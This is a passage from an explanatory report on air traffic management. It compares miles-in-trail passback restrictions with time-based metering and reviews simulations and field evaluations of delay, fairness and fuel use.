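| San Francisco | Five of 60 miles, four of 20 miles | 380 | 38 | 35 |
| Los Angeles | Four of 40 miles, six of 20 miles | 280 | 28 | 25 |

Each 60-mile gap leaves room for two Los Angeles aircraft, and each 40-mile gap leaves room for one from San Francisco. The first San Francisco aircraft needs no gap because nothing is ahead of it, so that stream has nine gaps for ten aircraft.

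These recommendations do not fully enforce the limit at Aberdeen. While both streams are running, San Francisco flights need to be 60 miles apart and Los Angeles flights 30 miles apart on average. The overall averages are lower because the last few San Francisco flights cross the fix after the Los Angeles stream has ended. If controllers upstream spaced the two streams evenly at 35 and 25 miles, aircraft would reach the merge faster than Aberdeen could accept them. At 450 knots, the last jet from Los Angeles would still have to be delayed by more than 12 minutes between the boundary and the fix. Controllers further along have to absorb the remaining delay because a single number per stream only roughly approximates the actual sequence of aircraft.

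### Why an old number can fail on new traffic

Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco say that facilities typically ask for the passback values they used before. The right values depend heavily on how traffic divides between the streams, so earlier values may not suit current traffic.

Suppose a center has a 20-mile limit at a merge where aircraft fly at 480 knots, which allows 24 an hour. When the two streams feeding the merge were equally busy, the center asked for 40 miles on each, or 12 aircraft an hour. Now one stream has 18 aircraft an hour and the other has six. The total is still 24, so all of them could pass if they were evenly spaced. But if the center asks for 40 miles again, only 12 an hour can get through from the busy stream. With the six from the quiet stream, 18 aircraft pass and a quarter of the merge's capacity goes unused. After one hour, six aircraft are waiting in the busy stream,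 and the next one faces a half-hour delay. Spacings of about 27 miles on the busy stream and 80 on the quiet one would have matched the traffic.

An old value can also be too loose. If a center normally leaves a quiet stream unrestricted and that stream becomes busy, too many aircraft reach the merge at once, and controllers there may have to put some in holding patterns.

A passback can specify the wrong hours as well as the wrong number of miles. Aircraft pass an upstream boundary well before they reach the constraint point, so the passback should usually end earlier than the original restriction. In one of Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco's runs, the restriction at Aberdeen lasted until 20:00 UTC, but the passback at Crazy Woman, Wyoming, could end at 18:46. Keeping the passback in force until 20:00 would have spaced out aircraft for 74 minutes longer than necessary.

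Calculating new values helps little if each stream is treated separately. Sheth, Gutierrez-Nolasco and Petersen had published an earlier version of the model in *Analysis and Modeling of Miles-in-Trail Restrictions in the National Airspace System* (2013). According to the 2014 paper, the earlier version imposed unnecessary delays because it considered each boundary on its own and could not adjust for short bursts of traffic in merging streams. It also sequenced aircraft by when they reached the boundaries, which were at different distances from the merge. Flights on the longer route, through Meeker, Colorado, were scheduled much later and received very large delays.

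The new version combines streams that merge. It also adds an imaginary boundary on the longer route, as far from the merge as the real boundary on the shorter one, so that the program compares aircraft at equivalent points.

### What a simulation of one day found

Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco then tried the new version on traffic from August 22, 2012. They imposed a 30-mile restriction on eastbound aircraft at Aberdeen from 16:00 to 20:00 UTC (11 a.m. to 3 p.m. local time). The aircraft followed CAN_1_East, the same ready-made detour as in the real order from July 2012. Flights from San Francisco came through Crazy Woman and flights from Los Angeles through Meeker. The two streams met at Rapid City, South Dakota, and continued to Aberdeen.

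The program first simulates every flight without a restriction and records when it would cross each boundary. It then works backward from Aberdeen. For each minute, it takes aircraft from the merging streams in turn and tries to place each one. If an aircraft does not fit, the program assigns it a delay to absorb further upstream and adds five miles to the required spacing. Once all the aircraft in that minute have places, it subtracts five miles. It repeats the process at the next boundary upstream and averages the spacings to get a passback for each boundary. The calculation takes about seven seconds for a four-hour period.

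The researchers added two allowances that traffic managers had suggested. One is how many minutes of delay an aircraft can absorb in the air at each boundary, and the other is the maximum delay for a flight still on the ground. They tried all 16 combinations of airborne allowances of 0, 2, 4 and 6 minutes and ground maximums of 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes. Total delay was lowest with 2 minutes in the air and up to 15 on the ground.

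The detour added 905 minutes of delay compared with the flights' original routes. The table shows how much more delay the restriction at Aberdeen added.

| Passback | Crazy Woman | Meeker | Rapid City | Additional delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 821 minutes |
| No allowance for delay in the air or on the ground | 55 miles | 50 miles | 30 miles | 1,225 minutes |
| 2 minutes in the air, up to 15 on the ground | 10 miles | 20 miles | 20 miles | 769 minutes |

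Passbacks with no allowance increased the delay by 404 minutes, or 49%. This is most likely because every small conflict between two aircraft went upstream, where it also increased the spacing for the aircraft behind them. A two-minute allowance equals 15 miles at 450 knots, which is enough to resolve many of these conflicts at the boundary where they occur.

The best passbacks saved 52 minutes, or about 6%, compared with none. That is roughly a minute for each of the 44 aircraft counted at Rapid City in the model. This is weak evidence that passbacks reduce delay, because the researchers chose the best of 16 combinations using the same day's traffic that they used to measure the saving. They give detailed results for only two of the 16, so we can't tell how many of the others did better than no passback.

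The model's error may also be larger than the saving. For the case with no allowance, it predicted 1,385 minutes of delay at Rapid City, 160 more than the 1,225 minutes in the table. The two figures may not cover exactly the same delay, but the gap between them is about three times the 52 minutes saved.

The best passbacks were also very loose, passing almost none of the restriction back to the outermost boundaries. At 450 knots, spacings of ten miles at Crazy Woman and 20 at Meeker would together let through up to 67 aircraft an hour, while the restriction at Aberdeen allows 15. The paper's text gives 20 miles for Crazy Woman instead of the ten in its table, which would still let through 45. Under these settings, the model assigned only 33 minutes of delay at the two outer boundaries, compared with 754 at Rapid City. Airborne flights absorbed most of the delay, and little moved to departure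 gates.

A passback could also be useful for spreading work among several centers, even if it left total delay unchanged. Without one, Minneapolis Center would have had to handle the 821 minutes of delay largely by itself. That is almost 19 minutes for each of the 44 aircraft, far more than controllers can usually absorb with small turns and speed changes. Minneapolis might have needed extensive holding, which would have added work in the airspace the restriction was meant to relieve.

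The simulation also differs from real operations in several ways:

- The data did not distinguish jets from propeller aircraft, so the model applied the restriction to both. The real order at Aberdeen covered only jets.
- The researchers acknowledge that traffic that day may not have been as dense as when the FAA actually orders 30 miles at Aberdeen.
- They report the total delay in each run, but not whether the aircraft were 30 miles apart at Aberdeen. In NASA's patent, a flight that reaches the maximum ground delay departs at once, even if it does not fit. If the simulation used the same rule, some of the time saved could have come from relaxing the restriction.

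Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco ran the model on two other routes, but the paper gives results only for this one. They also conclude that calculated passbacks are more efficient than historical ones, although none of the published runs uses a historical value. The argument against reusing historical values therefore relies on the arithmetic of merging streams, which is sound, and not on a measured comparison.

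The researchers write that the model is difficult to validate with real traffic and that only feedback from traffic managers could validate it for operational use. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2016), the agency was still looking for companies to license the method, which suggests that it had not become a standard tool by then.

### Evidence from real traffic

Passbacks are an established practice, but the published evidence does not show how often they form long chains or how much delay the chains cause. The 2004 counts of daily restrictions do not separate original restrictions from passbacks, and the flying times that Ostwald and colleagues measured leave out any delay that a passback moved to the ground.

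Earlier research does not appear to fill the gap. Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco summarize *Miles-in-Trail Operations: A Perspective* (Kopardekar, Green and colleagues, 2003) as a discussion of the strengths and weaknesses of modeling these restrictions.

News reports and audits describe delays that spread, but they don't separate out the delay caused by passbacks. AP's 2010 article *Report flight delays in NYC region bad as ever* covers a report in which the Department of Transportation's inspector general criticized the FAA for basing its limits on flights at Kennedy, LaGuardia and Newark on good weather. When the weather turned bad, there were too many flights, and controllers had to hold aircraft on the ground or add spacing between them, which disrupted travel across the country. Some of that disruption may have come from passbacks, but a late aircraft also delays its own next flight, wherever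 that goes.

Official delay figures may also leave out part of the effect. The FAA defines a reportable delay as one of 15 minutes or more. If a restriction passes through three centers and delays a flight by four minutes in each, the total is 12 minutes, which is still below the threshold.

The closest thing to a live test of moving delay far upstream used scheduled times instead of miles-in-trail spacing. In November 2004, traffic managers at Boston, Cleveland, New York and Washington Centers used a NASA prototype to decide when flights to Philadelphia should take off from airports up to 450 miles away. They did not meter flights in the air. In *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor*, Farley, Landry and colleagues (2005) report that airborne delay fell significantly without increasing gate-to-gate delay. Holding also disappeared during several periods when it was routine at Philadelphia.

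The trial covered only a few days, and one comparison used the same morning hour on two Thursdays a week apart, so differences in weather or traffic could have contributed. Still, the result suggests that flights bound for a congested airport can take their delay at distant airports without making the whole trip longer. Each flight received a departure time based on a shared schedule for Philadelphia, whereas a mileage passback would have applied the same gap to every aircraft in a stream.

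## How does time-based metering work?

The FAA's system for time-based metering, Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM), predicts when each aircraft will reach a congested point, assigns it a crossing time, and shows controllers how much they need to delay it. In a small example with two merging streams, metering causes less than half as much delay as a miles-in-trail restriction that protects the same point. But the schedule depends on accurate predictions, and someone has to decide which aircraft goes first.

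### From predicted times to scheduled times

TBFM first calculates each aircraft's estimated time of arrival (ETA), the time it would reach the constraint point if nobody delayed it. For arrivals, the constraint point is often a meter fix, where a center hands aircraft over to the terminal facility. The FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)*, part of its rules for traffic managers, lists the flight plan and wind forecasts among the inputs. TBFM uses radar tracks to update the ETA as the aircraft flies.

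The software then puts the aircraft in order, normally by ETA, and gives each one a scheduled time of arrival (STA). Erzberger (1995), in *Design Principles and Algorithms for Automated Air Traffic Management*, set out the rule for the Traffic Management Advisor, the tool that TBFM later replaced:

STA = the later of (the aircraft's own ETA) and (the STA of the aircraft ahead + the required interval)

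The FAA's 2012 web page *NextGen Uses Time to Minimize Delays at Busy Airports* gives an example with three flights to Newark that would all reach the edge of the terminal airspace at 11:00. TBFM leaves the first at 11:00 and moves the others to 11:05 and 11:10. If a fourth flight has an ETA of 11:20, it keeps that time and has no delay, because 11:20 is later than the next open slot at 11:15.

When aircraft are bunched, delaying one also delays those behind it, as happens under a miles-in-trail restriction. Erzberger calls this a delay ripple. But TBFM applies the interval to the whole flow at the constraint point, while a miles-in-trail restriction applies it to one stream, often far upstream.

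The required interval can also differ from one pair of aircraft to the next. At a meter fix, the traffic manager can specify a distance, which Erzberger's scheduler converts to a time using the following aircraft's ground speed. At the runway, the interval depends on the turbulence the leading aircraft leaves behind. In Erzberger's figures for still air, a large jet such as a Boeing 737 must land at least 135 seconds after a heavy jet such as a 747, but only 89 seconds after another 737. A single mileage for the whole stream would have to be large enough for aircraft following a 747, so it would leave unused time behind every 737.

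### When the time becomes fixed

The scheduler revises an aircraft's STA as predictions change, every 10 to 15 seconds in Erzberger's design. TBFM stops revising it when the aircraft crosses the freeze horizon, usually an arc at a set distance from the constraint point. Controllers need a stable target because delaying an aircraft by several minutes takes time and airspace, and a turn that suits one crossing time may be wrong for another.

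Erzberger put the freeze horizon 17 to 25 minutes of flying time from the meter fix. At 450 knots, that is about 130 to 190 nautical miles. Some later horizons are farther out. A 2017 MITRE and FAA paper, *Measuring Performance of Initial Ground-based Interval Management* (Lascara, Weitz and colleagues), gives 230 nautical miles for one set of arrival routes into Denver.

A distant freeze horizon gives controllers more room to work in, but TBFM then has to fix arrival times using older predictions. Idris, Chin and Evans (2019), in *Accrued Delay Application in Trajectory-Based Operations*, tested the effect in a NASA simulation of 187 flights to Newark. They fixed the times of flights from distant airports between 55 and 70 minutes before the scheduled arrival. Total delay grew as they fixed the times earlier, with the largest increase at 70 minutes. They explain that distant flights have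 already taken most of the places by the time flights from nearby airports ask for one.

### How controllers meet the time

Controllers see a countdown of the delay each aircraft still has to absorb, which is its STA minus its current ETA. They delay aircraft with the same methods they use for a miles-in-trail restriction, but each aircraft has its own target, and controllers can stop delaying it once its countdown reaches zero.

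The scheduler almost always requires an aircraft to lose time rather than make it up. Lascara and colleagues explain that this is deliberate, because controllers can delay an aircraft more easily than speed it up.

TBFM can also suggest a speed that would remove the difference between the ETA and the STA, and the controller decides whether to use it. TBFM suggests nothing if the difference is below a set threshold, such as 30 seconds, if no speed would solve the problem, or if the aircraft is climbing or descending. Slowing down in cruise can use less fuel than vectoring during the descent, according to Lascara and colleagues.

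Speed changes alone can absorb only a little delay, and Lascara and colleagues report that TBFM sometimes suggested speeds outside the range controllers were comfortable assigning. In those cases, a controller might first vector the aircraft to absorb part of the delay, then assign a more ordinary speed to absorb the rest.

Metering doesn't create capacity, so a long enough rush will produce more delay than controllers can absorb in the air. The FAA requires the facility that runs the metering to watch for this and act before delays exceed what its sectors can handle.

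### Spreading the delay over a longer route

Some airports, including Newark, lie too close to the edge of their center for its controllers to absorb much delay. In 2008, the FAA began metering Newark arrivals through four centers (New York, Boston, Cleveland and Washington) on a single schedule. At some peak times, controllers start adjusting flights nearly 400 miles away, according to the FAA. The shared schedule gives each center crossing times for individual aircraft, which a passback does not.

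The FAA has since added metering points along the way, each with its own freeze horizon and its own STA. Extended metering adds points far upstream, and coupled metering links points so that they share the delay. Lascara and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must lose five minutes during a busy period:

| Stretch of the route | Delay to absorb |
|---|---|
| From the extended metering point's freeze horizon to that point | 2 minutes |
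| From the coupled metering point's freeze horizon to that point | 2 minutes |
| From the meter fix's freeze horizon to the meter fix | 1 minute |

An aircraft can lose about two minutes by slowing from 450 to 420 knots over 200 nautical miles, so if the stretches are long enough, controllers may not need to turn it. Aircraft cross the coupled point in the same order as they cross the meter fix. The order at the extended point can be different, because aircraft from other directions may join the flow later.

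Splitting the route also limits prediction error. Erzberger writes that errors in the ETA grow roughly in proportion to the flying time that remains. Suppose a jet's expected ground speed is 450 knots, but the headwind is five knots stronger than forecast. The jet is nine seconds late after 100 nautical miles. If the controller assigned one speed 400 miles out and never adjusted it, the jet would reach the target 36 seconds late from the wind alone. With several metering points, TBFM makes a new prediction for each stretch, and the controller can correct the error before it builds up.

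### How accurate the crossings need to be

Aircraft need to cross the meter fix close enough to their scheduled times that terminal controllers can merge them without much vectoring. Lascara and colleagues cite two modeling studies of how close that is. The Phoenix study found that crossing times needed a standard deviation of 15 seconds for aircraft to stay on their published arrival routes. In the Atlanta study, the standard deviation needed to be 10 seconds to avoid vectoring near the airport while keeping the runways as busy as possible.

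With a standard deviation of 15 seconds, about 95% of aircraft cross within 30 seconds of their scheduled time. The gaps between aircraft vary more, because both aircraft in a pair can be early or late. If their errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of about 21 seconds, so a planned gap of two minutes would be shorter than 78 seconds or longer than 162 seconds about one time in 20.

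These requirements are stricter than the rule for controllers at the time. Lascara and colleagues cite an FAA notice that required controllers to meet metering times within a minute either way. The countdown for Phoenix arrivals was rounded to the nearest minute, so controllers couldn't have aimed to be within 15 seconds. At Denver, it was rounded to the nearest 10 seconds.

### Why the schedule saves some delay for the end

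Metering also has to divide each aircraft's delay between high-altitude airspace far from the airport and terminal airspace close to it. Erzberger describes a long-running disagreement about this. Pilots and airlines wanted aircraft to be delayed near the airport, because they feared that earlier delays would leave the runway short of traffic. Controllers and traffic managers wanted most of the delay farther out, because holding aircraft near the airport creates a lot of work and can become chaotic enough to reduce the landing rate.

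Delay burns less fuel at high altitude, which favors the controllers' side. In Erzberger's model of a Boeing 727, each minute of delay burns 120 pounds of fuel at 30,000 feet and 180 pounds at 3,000 feet.

If aircraft absorb all their delay before the meter fix, they fly from there to the runway in the shortest possible time, so an aircraft that crosses the fix 60 seconds late also lands 60 seconds late. The runway sits idle for that minute, and if traffic is dense, the aircraft behind are late as well. If each aircraft still has a minute or two of delay to absorb after the fix, controllers can remove some of it for a late aircraft and avoid the gap at the runway.

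Erzberger measured this effect by simulating thousands of 90-minute rushes at a single runway, with traffic slightly above what the runway could sustain. When every aircraft crossed the meter fix exactly on time, the average delay was 280 seconds. He then added crossing errors like those of the metering system at Fort Worth Center, where about 95% of aircraft crossed within 180 seconds of their scheduled time. These errors added 80 seconds to the average delay and 230 pounds to the average fuel burn when no delay was planned for the terminal airspace. They added only 11 seconds to the average delay when up to 180 seconds of each aircraft's delay could take place there.

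According to Erzberger, the airspace near the airport can in practice absorb only about 100 seconds of delay per aircraft. His scheduler therefore sets a maximum delay for the terminal airspace and moves any excess upstream. If the maximum is 100 seconds and an aircraft must lose 280, it loses 180 before the meter fix and 100 after it. The more accurately aircraft meet their crossing times, the less delay is worth leaving for the terminal airspace. To minimize fuel use, Erzberger suggests setting the maximum at about two thirds of the crossing error, using the same 95% measure.

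### Flights from nearby airports

A flight from a nearby airport may take off inside the freeze horizon, after TBFM has fixed the times of aircraft from farther away. TBFM finds a gap that those aircraft have left and works backward to a takeoff time, and the tower holds the flight until then. Suppose a flight could take off at 10:00 and needs 40 minutes to reach the meter fix, but the first free place there is at 10:52. Its release time is 10:12, and it spends the 12 minutes on the ground instead of in a holding pattern. The FAA's software can also calculate release times for flights that have to fit into a miles-in-trail restriction.

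Takeoff times are hard to predict. Idris and colleagues used a standard deviation of 4.4 minutes for the difference between assigned and actual takeoff times, based on real data. At an airport that accepts 44 arrivals an hour, as in their simulation, a place comes up about every 82 seconds, so a flight that leaves four minutes late misses its place by several positions. TBFM has to assign it another, and the original place may go unused. Lascara and colleagues mention that controllers sometimes had to vector aircraft that were on schedule to make room for a flight that had taken off without a TBFM release time.

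Flights from nearby airports also tend to get more delay. Idris and colleagues cite an earlier study of Newark in which these flights averaged ten minutes of delay, compared with three for flights from farther away. This is partly because a ground delay program may already have held a flight at its departure airport, and TBFM doesn't account for that delay when it adds its own.

### When the schedule has to change

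TBFM normally doesn't change an aircraft's scheduled time once it has been fixed. But if a storm closes a runway while dozens of aircraft are on their way, the schedule brings in more aircraft than the airport can accept, and traffic managers have to recalculate times that were already fixed. The FAA calls this rescheduling, or "rippling". A traffic manager can order it directly, and some changes to TBFM's settings trigger it automatically.

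Rescheduling is disruptive because the aircraft it affects are already close. Suppose ten aircraft are inside the freeze horizon, scheduled to cross the meter fix two minutes apart, and the first is about to cross. The airport then loses capacity, so the interval has to grow to three minutes. The second aircraft must lose one more minute, the third two more and the tenth nine more. The tenth was due in 18 minutes and now has to take 27 to cover the same distance. Controllers would probably have to put it in a holding pattern.

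A shorter interval can also come too late to help aircraft that have already absorbed their delay. If the interval shrinks from three minutes to two, the tenth aircraft could in principle cross nine minutes sooner, but not if it has already spent those nine minutes flying a longer path.

Erzberger says controllers try to avoid changing fixed times because doing so adds work and creates complicated traffic problems. A new schedule can also change the order of the aircraft, so a controller who has just slowed one jet to let another pass may need to reverse the instruction. The FAA requires the facility in charge to coordinate with the affected sectors and supporting facilities before changing the schedule.

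### The same traffic under both methods

An example shows where metering saves time. Suppose two streams merge at a point that can accept one aircraft every two minutes, and all the aircraft fly at 450 knots, so they cover 15 miles in two minutes. Stream A has six aircraft with ETAs one minute apart, from minute 0 to minute 5. Stream B has one aircraft, due at minute 6.

A traffic manager who expects equally busy streams would order double the spacing, or 30 miles, on each. One who expects light traffic in stream B might instead order 20 miles on stream A alone and let controllers at the merge take the aircraft in order of arrival. The table shows the minute at which each aircraft crosses the merge.

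| Aircraft | ETA | Metering | 30 miles on each stream | 20 miles on stream A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| A3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5.3 |
| A4 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 9.3 |
| A5 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 11.3 |
| A6 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 13.3 |
| B1 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 7.3 |
| Total delay | – | 21 | 45 | 28.3 |

Metering fills every place at the merge until the last aircraft crosses at minute 12. The 30-mile restriction leaves the places at minutes 2, 10, 14 and 18 empty because it keeps them free for stream B, which has only one aircraft. As a result, total delay is more than double what it is under metering, and the last aircraft crosses eight minutes later.

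The 20-mile restriction causes much less delay, about 28 minutes. Stream A still arrives slightly more slowly than the merge could accept it. The single aircraft from stream B arrives 40 seconds after A3 and has to wait, which delays two of the aircraft behind it.

A 15-mile restriction on stream A would have matched metering's 21 minutes of total delay, if controllers at the merge could fit in the aircraft from stream B. The saving therefore comes from knowing which aircraft are on their way, not from using minutes instead of miles. A traffic manager who knew exactly what was coming could choose 15 miles, but would have to choose the spacing again for the next group of aircraft. TBFM makes that adjustment automatically for each aircraft.

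The example favors metering because it assumes that every prediction is right and every aircraft crosses exactly on time. If A3 crossed 30 seconds late, every aircraft behind it would also be 30 seconds late, since the metered schedule has no spare places. The 30-mile restriction leaves enough unused places to absorb some errors.

### Who should go first?

Metering delays the aircraft from stream B by six minutes, the longest delay of the seven, although the congestion came from stream A. Under the 30-mile restriction, it has no delay. Metering by ETA puts all seven aircraft in one queue, and this one is last. The 30-mile restriction in effect reserves half the capacity for each stream, so an aircraft in a quiet stream doesn't have to wait because of a rush in the other.

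In this example, the order affects how the delay is divided among the aircraft but not the total. If stream B's aircraft crossed at minute 6 and the last three from stream A each moved back two minutes, the total would still be 21 minutes.

TBFM usually schedules aircraft first come, first served. Erzberger writes that this generally produces schedules people regard as fair, but the result depends on where "first" is measured. His scheduler spaces out aircraft at their own meter fixes, then sets the landing order by when each could land after that spacing. Suppose each stream in the example had to pass its own fix at two-minute intervals before the merge. A4 would then reach the merge at minute 6 and tie with the aircraft from stream B, which would wait two minutes at most. In simulations, Erzberger found this method fairer and slightly more efficient than ordering by the original ETAs.

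The location of the freeze horizon also affects which flights go first. When Idris and colleagues studied Newark, it was 472 miles out for flights from the south, 406 for flights from the west and 360 for flights from the north. Flights from the south therefore got a fixed time earlier, when they were competing with fewer aircraft. In the simulation, fixing times 63 minutes before arrival for every direction cut metering delay by at least 100 minutes compared with fixing them at set distances. That was about a quarter of the metering delay if flights could not speed up. Delay fell because TBFM no longer fixed the times of some later arrivals before those of earlier ones, which had left gaps in the schedule.

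Changing the landing order can also increase capacity when aircraft need different intervals. With Erzberger's landing intervals, two heavy jets and two large jets take 359 seconds from the first landing to the last if they alternate, starting with a heavy jet, and 291 seconds if both large jets land first. But a scheduler that optimizes only for efficiency can be very unfair. Erzberger shows that always picking the aircraft that can land soonest could, in realistic traffic, leave the aircraft at one meter fix waiting indefinitely. He suggests letting an aircraft fall no more than three to five places behind its original position.

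Idris and colleagues propose ranking flights by the delay they have already had, including delay from a ground delay program. Their method starts with the normal TBFM schedule and takes the flight with the most delay so far. It tries moving that flight to each earlier place it could reach, shifting the displaced flights later. It keeps a change only if it reduces either the total delay or the spread of delays between flights without increasing the other. It then repeats this for the flight with the next most delay.

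The paper works through an example with five flights. Flight C keeps its place because TBFM has already fixed its time.

| Flight | ETA | Delay already suffered (minutes) | Final delay, first come first served | Final delay, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7:00 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 7:01 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 7:02 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 7:02 | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| E | 7:04 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Total | – | 29 | 50 | 49 |

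Ranking reduces the standard deviation of the delays from 7.4 minutes to 4.4. Moving flight D up cuts the worst delay from 21 minutes to 16, and moving flight E up cuts it to 15. Most of the added delay falls on flight B, whose delay triples. The total delay falls by a minute, but only because flight A can follow D more closely than B could follow A.

In the Newark simulation, ranking reduced metering delay by 3% to 12% when every flight took off exactly on time. With fixed-distance horizons and no speeding up, it saved only about 60 minutes, compared with the 2,697 minutes of delay that the ground delay program had already imposed on the same traffic. Ranking reduced the spread of delays by only 2% to 6%.

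Realistic takeoff errors made the results less reliable. Depending on the settings, ranking all flights cut metering delay by as much as 14% or raised it by as much as 12%. The increases came from holding places for flights still on the ground. When those flights left late, their places went unused, and aircraft already in the air had been delayed unnecessarily. Ranking only airborne flights avoided this problem and never increased metering delay. But these results come from one traffic scenario with one set of takeoff errors, so the exact percentages could easily be different on another day.

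## Has time-based metering worked better?

In most published evaluations, metering did better than the practice it replaced, but few compare it with miles-in-trail restrictions. The closest comparisons come from Los Angeles, where miles-in-trail restrictions fell by about a quarter after a metering tool was introduced, and from a short trial at Philadelphia, where airborne delay fell. An evaluation at Fort Worth compared a new metering tool with an older one, and a study of 29 airports compared 2015 with 2010. No published study appears to measure how much delay metering saves over miles-in-trail restrictions on the same traffic.

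### Comparisons with mileage restrictions

After Los Angeles Center began using the Traffic Management Advisor (TMA), the restrictions it imposed on Oakland Center for traffic to Los Angeles airport fell by 24%, measured as spacing multiplied by duration. A 20-mile restriction that lasts five hours, for example, counts as 100. Ostwald and colleagues take the 24% figure from the Free Flight Program's December 2003 report.

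Traffic managers could achieve the same 24% by keeping the 20 miles and ending the restriction 72 minutes early, or by keeping the five hours and ordering about 15 miles. At 450 knots, the first change leaves the limit at 22.5 aircraft an hour while the restriction lasts, and the second raises it to about 30. The figure doesn't show which of these happened, or how much delay flights avoided.

Ostwald and colleagues say the tool gave traffic managers a better picture of the traffic, which helped most when demand was low. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from better information and not from metering itself. Delay may well have fallen by less than 24%, because restrictions delay few aircraft when demand is low. The result covers only one pair of centers, and a drop in traffic would also have reduced the measure.

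*Traffic Management Advisor (TMA)*, a paper by Robinson from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, also reports a "significant reduction" in mileage restrictions on arrivals where facilities used TMA. Robinson adds that facilities sometimes suspended it because of bad weather. This makes evaluations harder to interpret, because if facilities turn metering off on the worst days, the days with metering will look better even if it doesn't help.

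The Philadelphia trial of November 2004, in which traffic managers scheduled takeoffs from distant airports, came closest to a direct test. Farley and colleagues compared it with the FAA's usual techniques, which they describe as miles-in-trail spacing and airborne holding. They saw less airborne delay, less vectoring near the airport, a shorter final approach and better spacing between landings. The FAA was convinced enough to hire a contractor to build the main parts of the prototype into its operational system.

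But the trial was brief. It also set only departure times, so it can't show whether controllers would have reduced delay more by metering aircraft in the air. And because the usual techniques included both mileage restrictions and holding, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from replacing the restrictions.

### A new metering tool against an old one

NASA and the FAA tested TMA at Fort Worth Center in the summer of 1996, on traffic into Dallas/Fort Worth, then the second busiest airport in the world. *Design and Operational Evaluation of the Traffic Management Advisor* (Swenson, Hoang and colleagues, 1997) reports that the center used TMA during 39 rushes, some in bad weather.

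Fort Worth already metered its arrivals with an older program. It scheduled aircraft to a single point representing all the runways and ignored the spacing each runway needed. The evaluation therefore shows what a better schedule can add to metering, but provides little evidence about mileage restrictions.

The researchers did not have enough data to compare every rush, so they concentrated on the one at 11:30 in the morning. It was among the hardest to manage, because the heaviest traffic switched from the east to the west partway through. They measured delay by predicting when each aircraft would cross the meter fix, 19 minutes before it got there, and comparing that with the actual crossing time. With TMA:

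- Average delay was 70 seconds lower per aircraft, after allowing for the number of aircraft in the rush.
- The standard deviation of the delays was about 30% smaller, so aircraft shared the delay more evenly.
- The standard deviation of the errors in crossing times was 40% smaller.

Traffic managers at the terminal facility also reported that they could raise the airport's average acceptance rate from 102 to 108 aircraft an hour, because arrivals had become more predictable.

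That higher rate could account for the whole 70 seconds. Suppose 80 aircraft arrive in a rush, with another always waiting to land. The last one lands after about 47 minutes at 102 an hour, or about 44 minutes at 108 an hour. The average saving is about 80 seconds per aircraft. If the higher rate applied during the 11:30 rushes, TMA may have helped mainly by making traffic managers confident that they could safely accept more aircraft.

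The researchers' chart shows only seven rushes with the older program and five with TMA, and the number of aircraft explains only about a quarter of the variation in average delay between rushes. A few days of unusual weather could have changed the result considerably. Swenson and colleagues say the comparison only indicates trends.

Staff at the center estimated that TMA saved about two to three minutes per aircraft, more than the data showed. When the researchers showed them the analysis, controllers replied that they had worked thousands of rushes with the older program and that a longer trial would have come closer to their estimate. They could be right, but knowing which tool they were using may have influenced their impressions. They did like TMA, and although the original plan was to remove it after the trial, both facilities, the controllers' union and the airlines' trade association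 asked to keep it.

### Fuel use in descent at 29 airports

An aircraft uses the least fuel in descent if it descends continuously from its cruising altitude. When controllers need to space or merge traffic, they often have it level off partway, where it burns more fuel per mile. The FAA has designed arrival procedures that allow continuous descents, but controllers can't always let aircraft follow them when traffic is heavy. Metering should make this easier, because controllers do more of the spacing before the descent begins.

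Howell and Dean (2017), in *Have Descents really become more Efficient?*, tested this at 29 of the 30 main American airports. They took radar tracks from 12 days in fiscal 2010 and 16 days in fiscal 2015, which the FAA had chosen to represent each year's traffic and weather. They identified every stretch within 100 nautical miles of the airport where an aircraft flew level. They used a performance model for each aircraft type to estimate how much fuel the aircraft burned on those stretches and how much it would have burned over the same distance at cruising altitude. The difference is the fuel a better descent could have saved.

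At Dallas/Fort Worth, for example, the median flight could have saved 14.5 gallons in 2010 and 5.2 gallons in 2015, so the potential saving fell by 64%. Howell and Dean averaged these percentages across three groups of airports. As a check, they did the same with two FAA scorecard measures that start in 2011.

| Airports in 2015 | Fuel that could still be saved | Time that could still be saved | Distance in level flight | Number of level-offs |
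|---|---|---|---|---|
| No efficient descent procedures | 4.2% lower | 3.0% lower | 2.9% higher | 0.1% higher |
| Efficient descent procedures only | 7.5% lower | 15.8% lower | 8.1% lower | 8.4% lower |
| Efficient descent procedures and metering | 42.6% lower | 39.1% lower | 17.9% lower | 15.7% lower |

Airports with both the procedures and metering improved most on every measure. Their advantage was 35 percentage points for fuel but only about ten for the distance in level flight.

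The FAA did not choose the metering airports at random, so they may have improved for other reasons. The groups are also small. The averages imply that 12 airports had both metering and the procedures, seven had only the procedures and ten did not have the procedures. Howell and Dean did not adjust for changes in aircraft types, runway use or weather between the two years.

Their results at different levels of congestion suggest that something besides metering helped the airports that had it. They expected the procedures to be enough when an airport was quiet, and metering to matter more as it got busier. But the airports with metering had their largest improvement, 48.8%, in quiet periods, when airports with efficient descent procedures but no metering improved by 7.7%, a gap of 41 percentage points. In the busiest periods, the gap was 36 points, excluding Memphis, an outlier where the fuel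 that could be saved roughly quadrupled. If metering explained most of the difference, the gap should have widened with congestion. Perhaps the airports with metering also had better-designed procedures or simpler airspace.

The averages also count every airport equally, whatever its traffic or potential fuel savings. At San Diego, the potential saving fell by about 46%, from 4.5 gallons a flight to 2.5. At New York's Kennedy airport, it fell by almost as many gallons, from 26.9 to 24.8, but that was only 8%. Newark, Philadelphia and Chicago Midway, which also had a lot of fuel to save in 2010, all improved by less than 11%. The 42.6% therefore doesn't mean that metering cut wasted fuel across the whole system by nearly that much.

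Howell and Dean measured only vertical efficiency. An aircraft that flew a long detour at cruising altitude and then descended without leveling off would count as efficient, even if the detour used more fuel than the descent saved. They recommend measuring detours next. They also did not separate metered from unmetered airports among those that lacked efficient descent procedures, so we can't tell from their results what metering does without those procedures.

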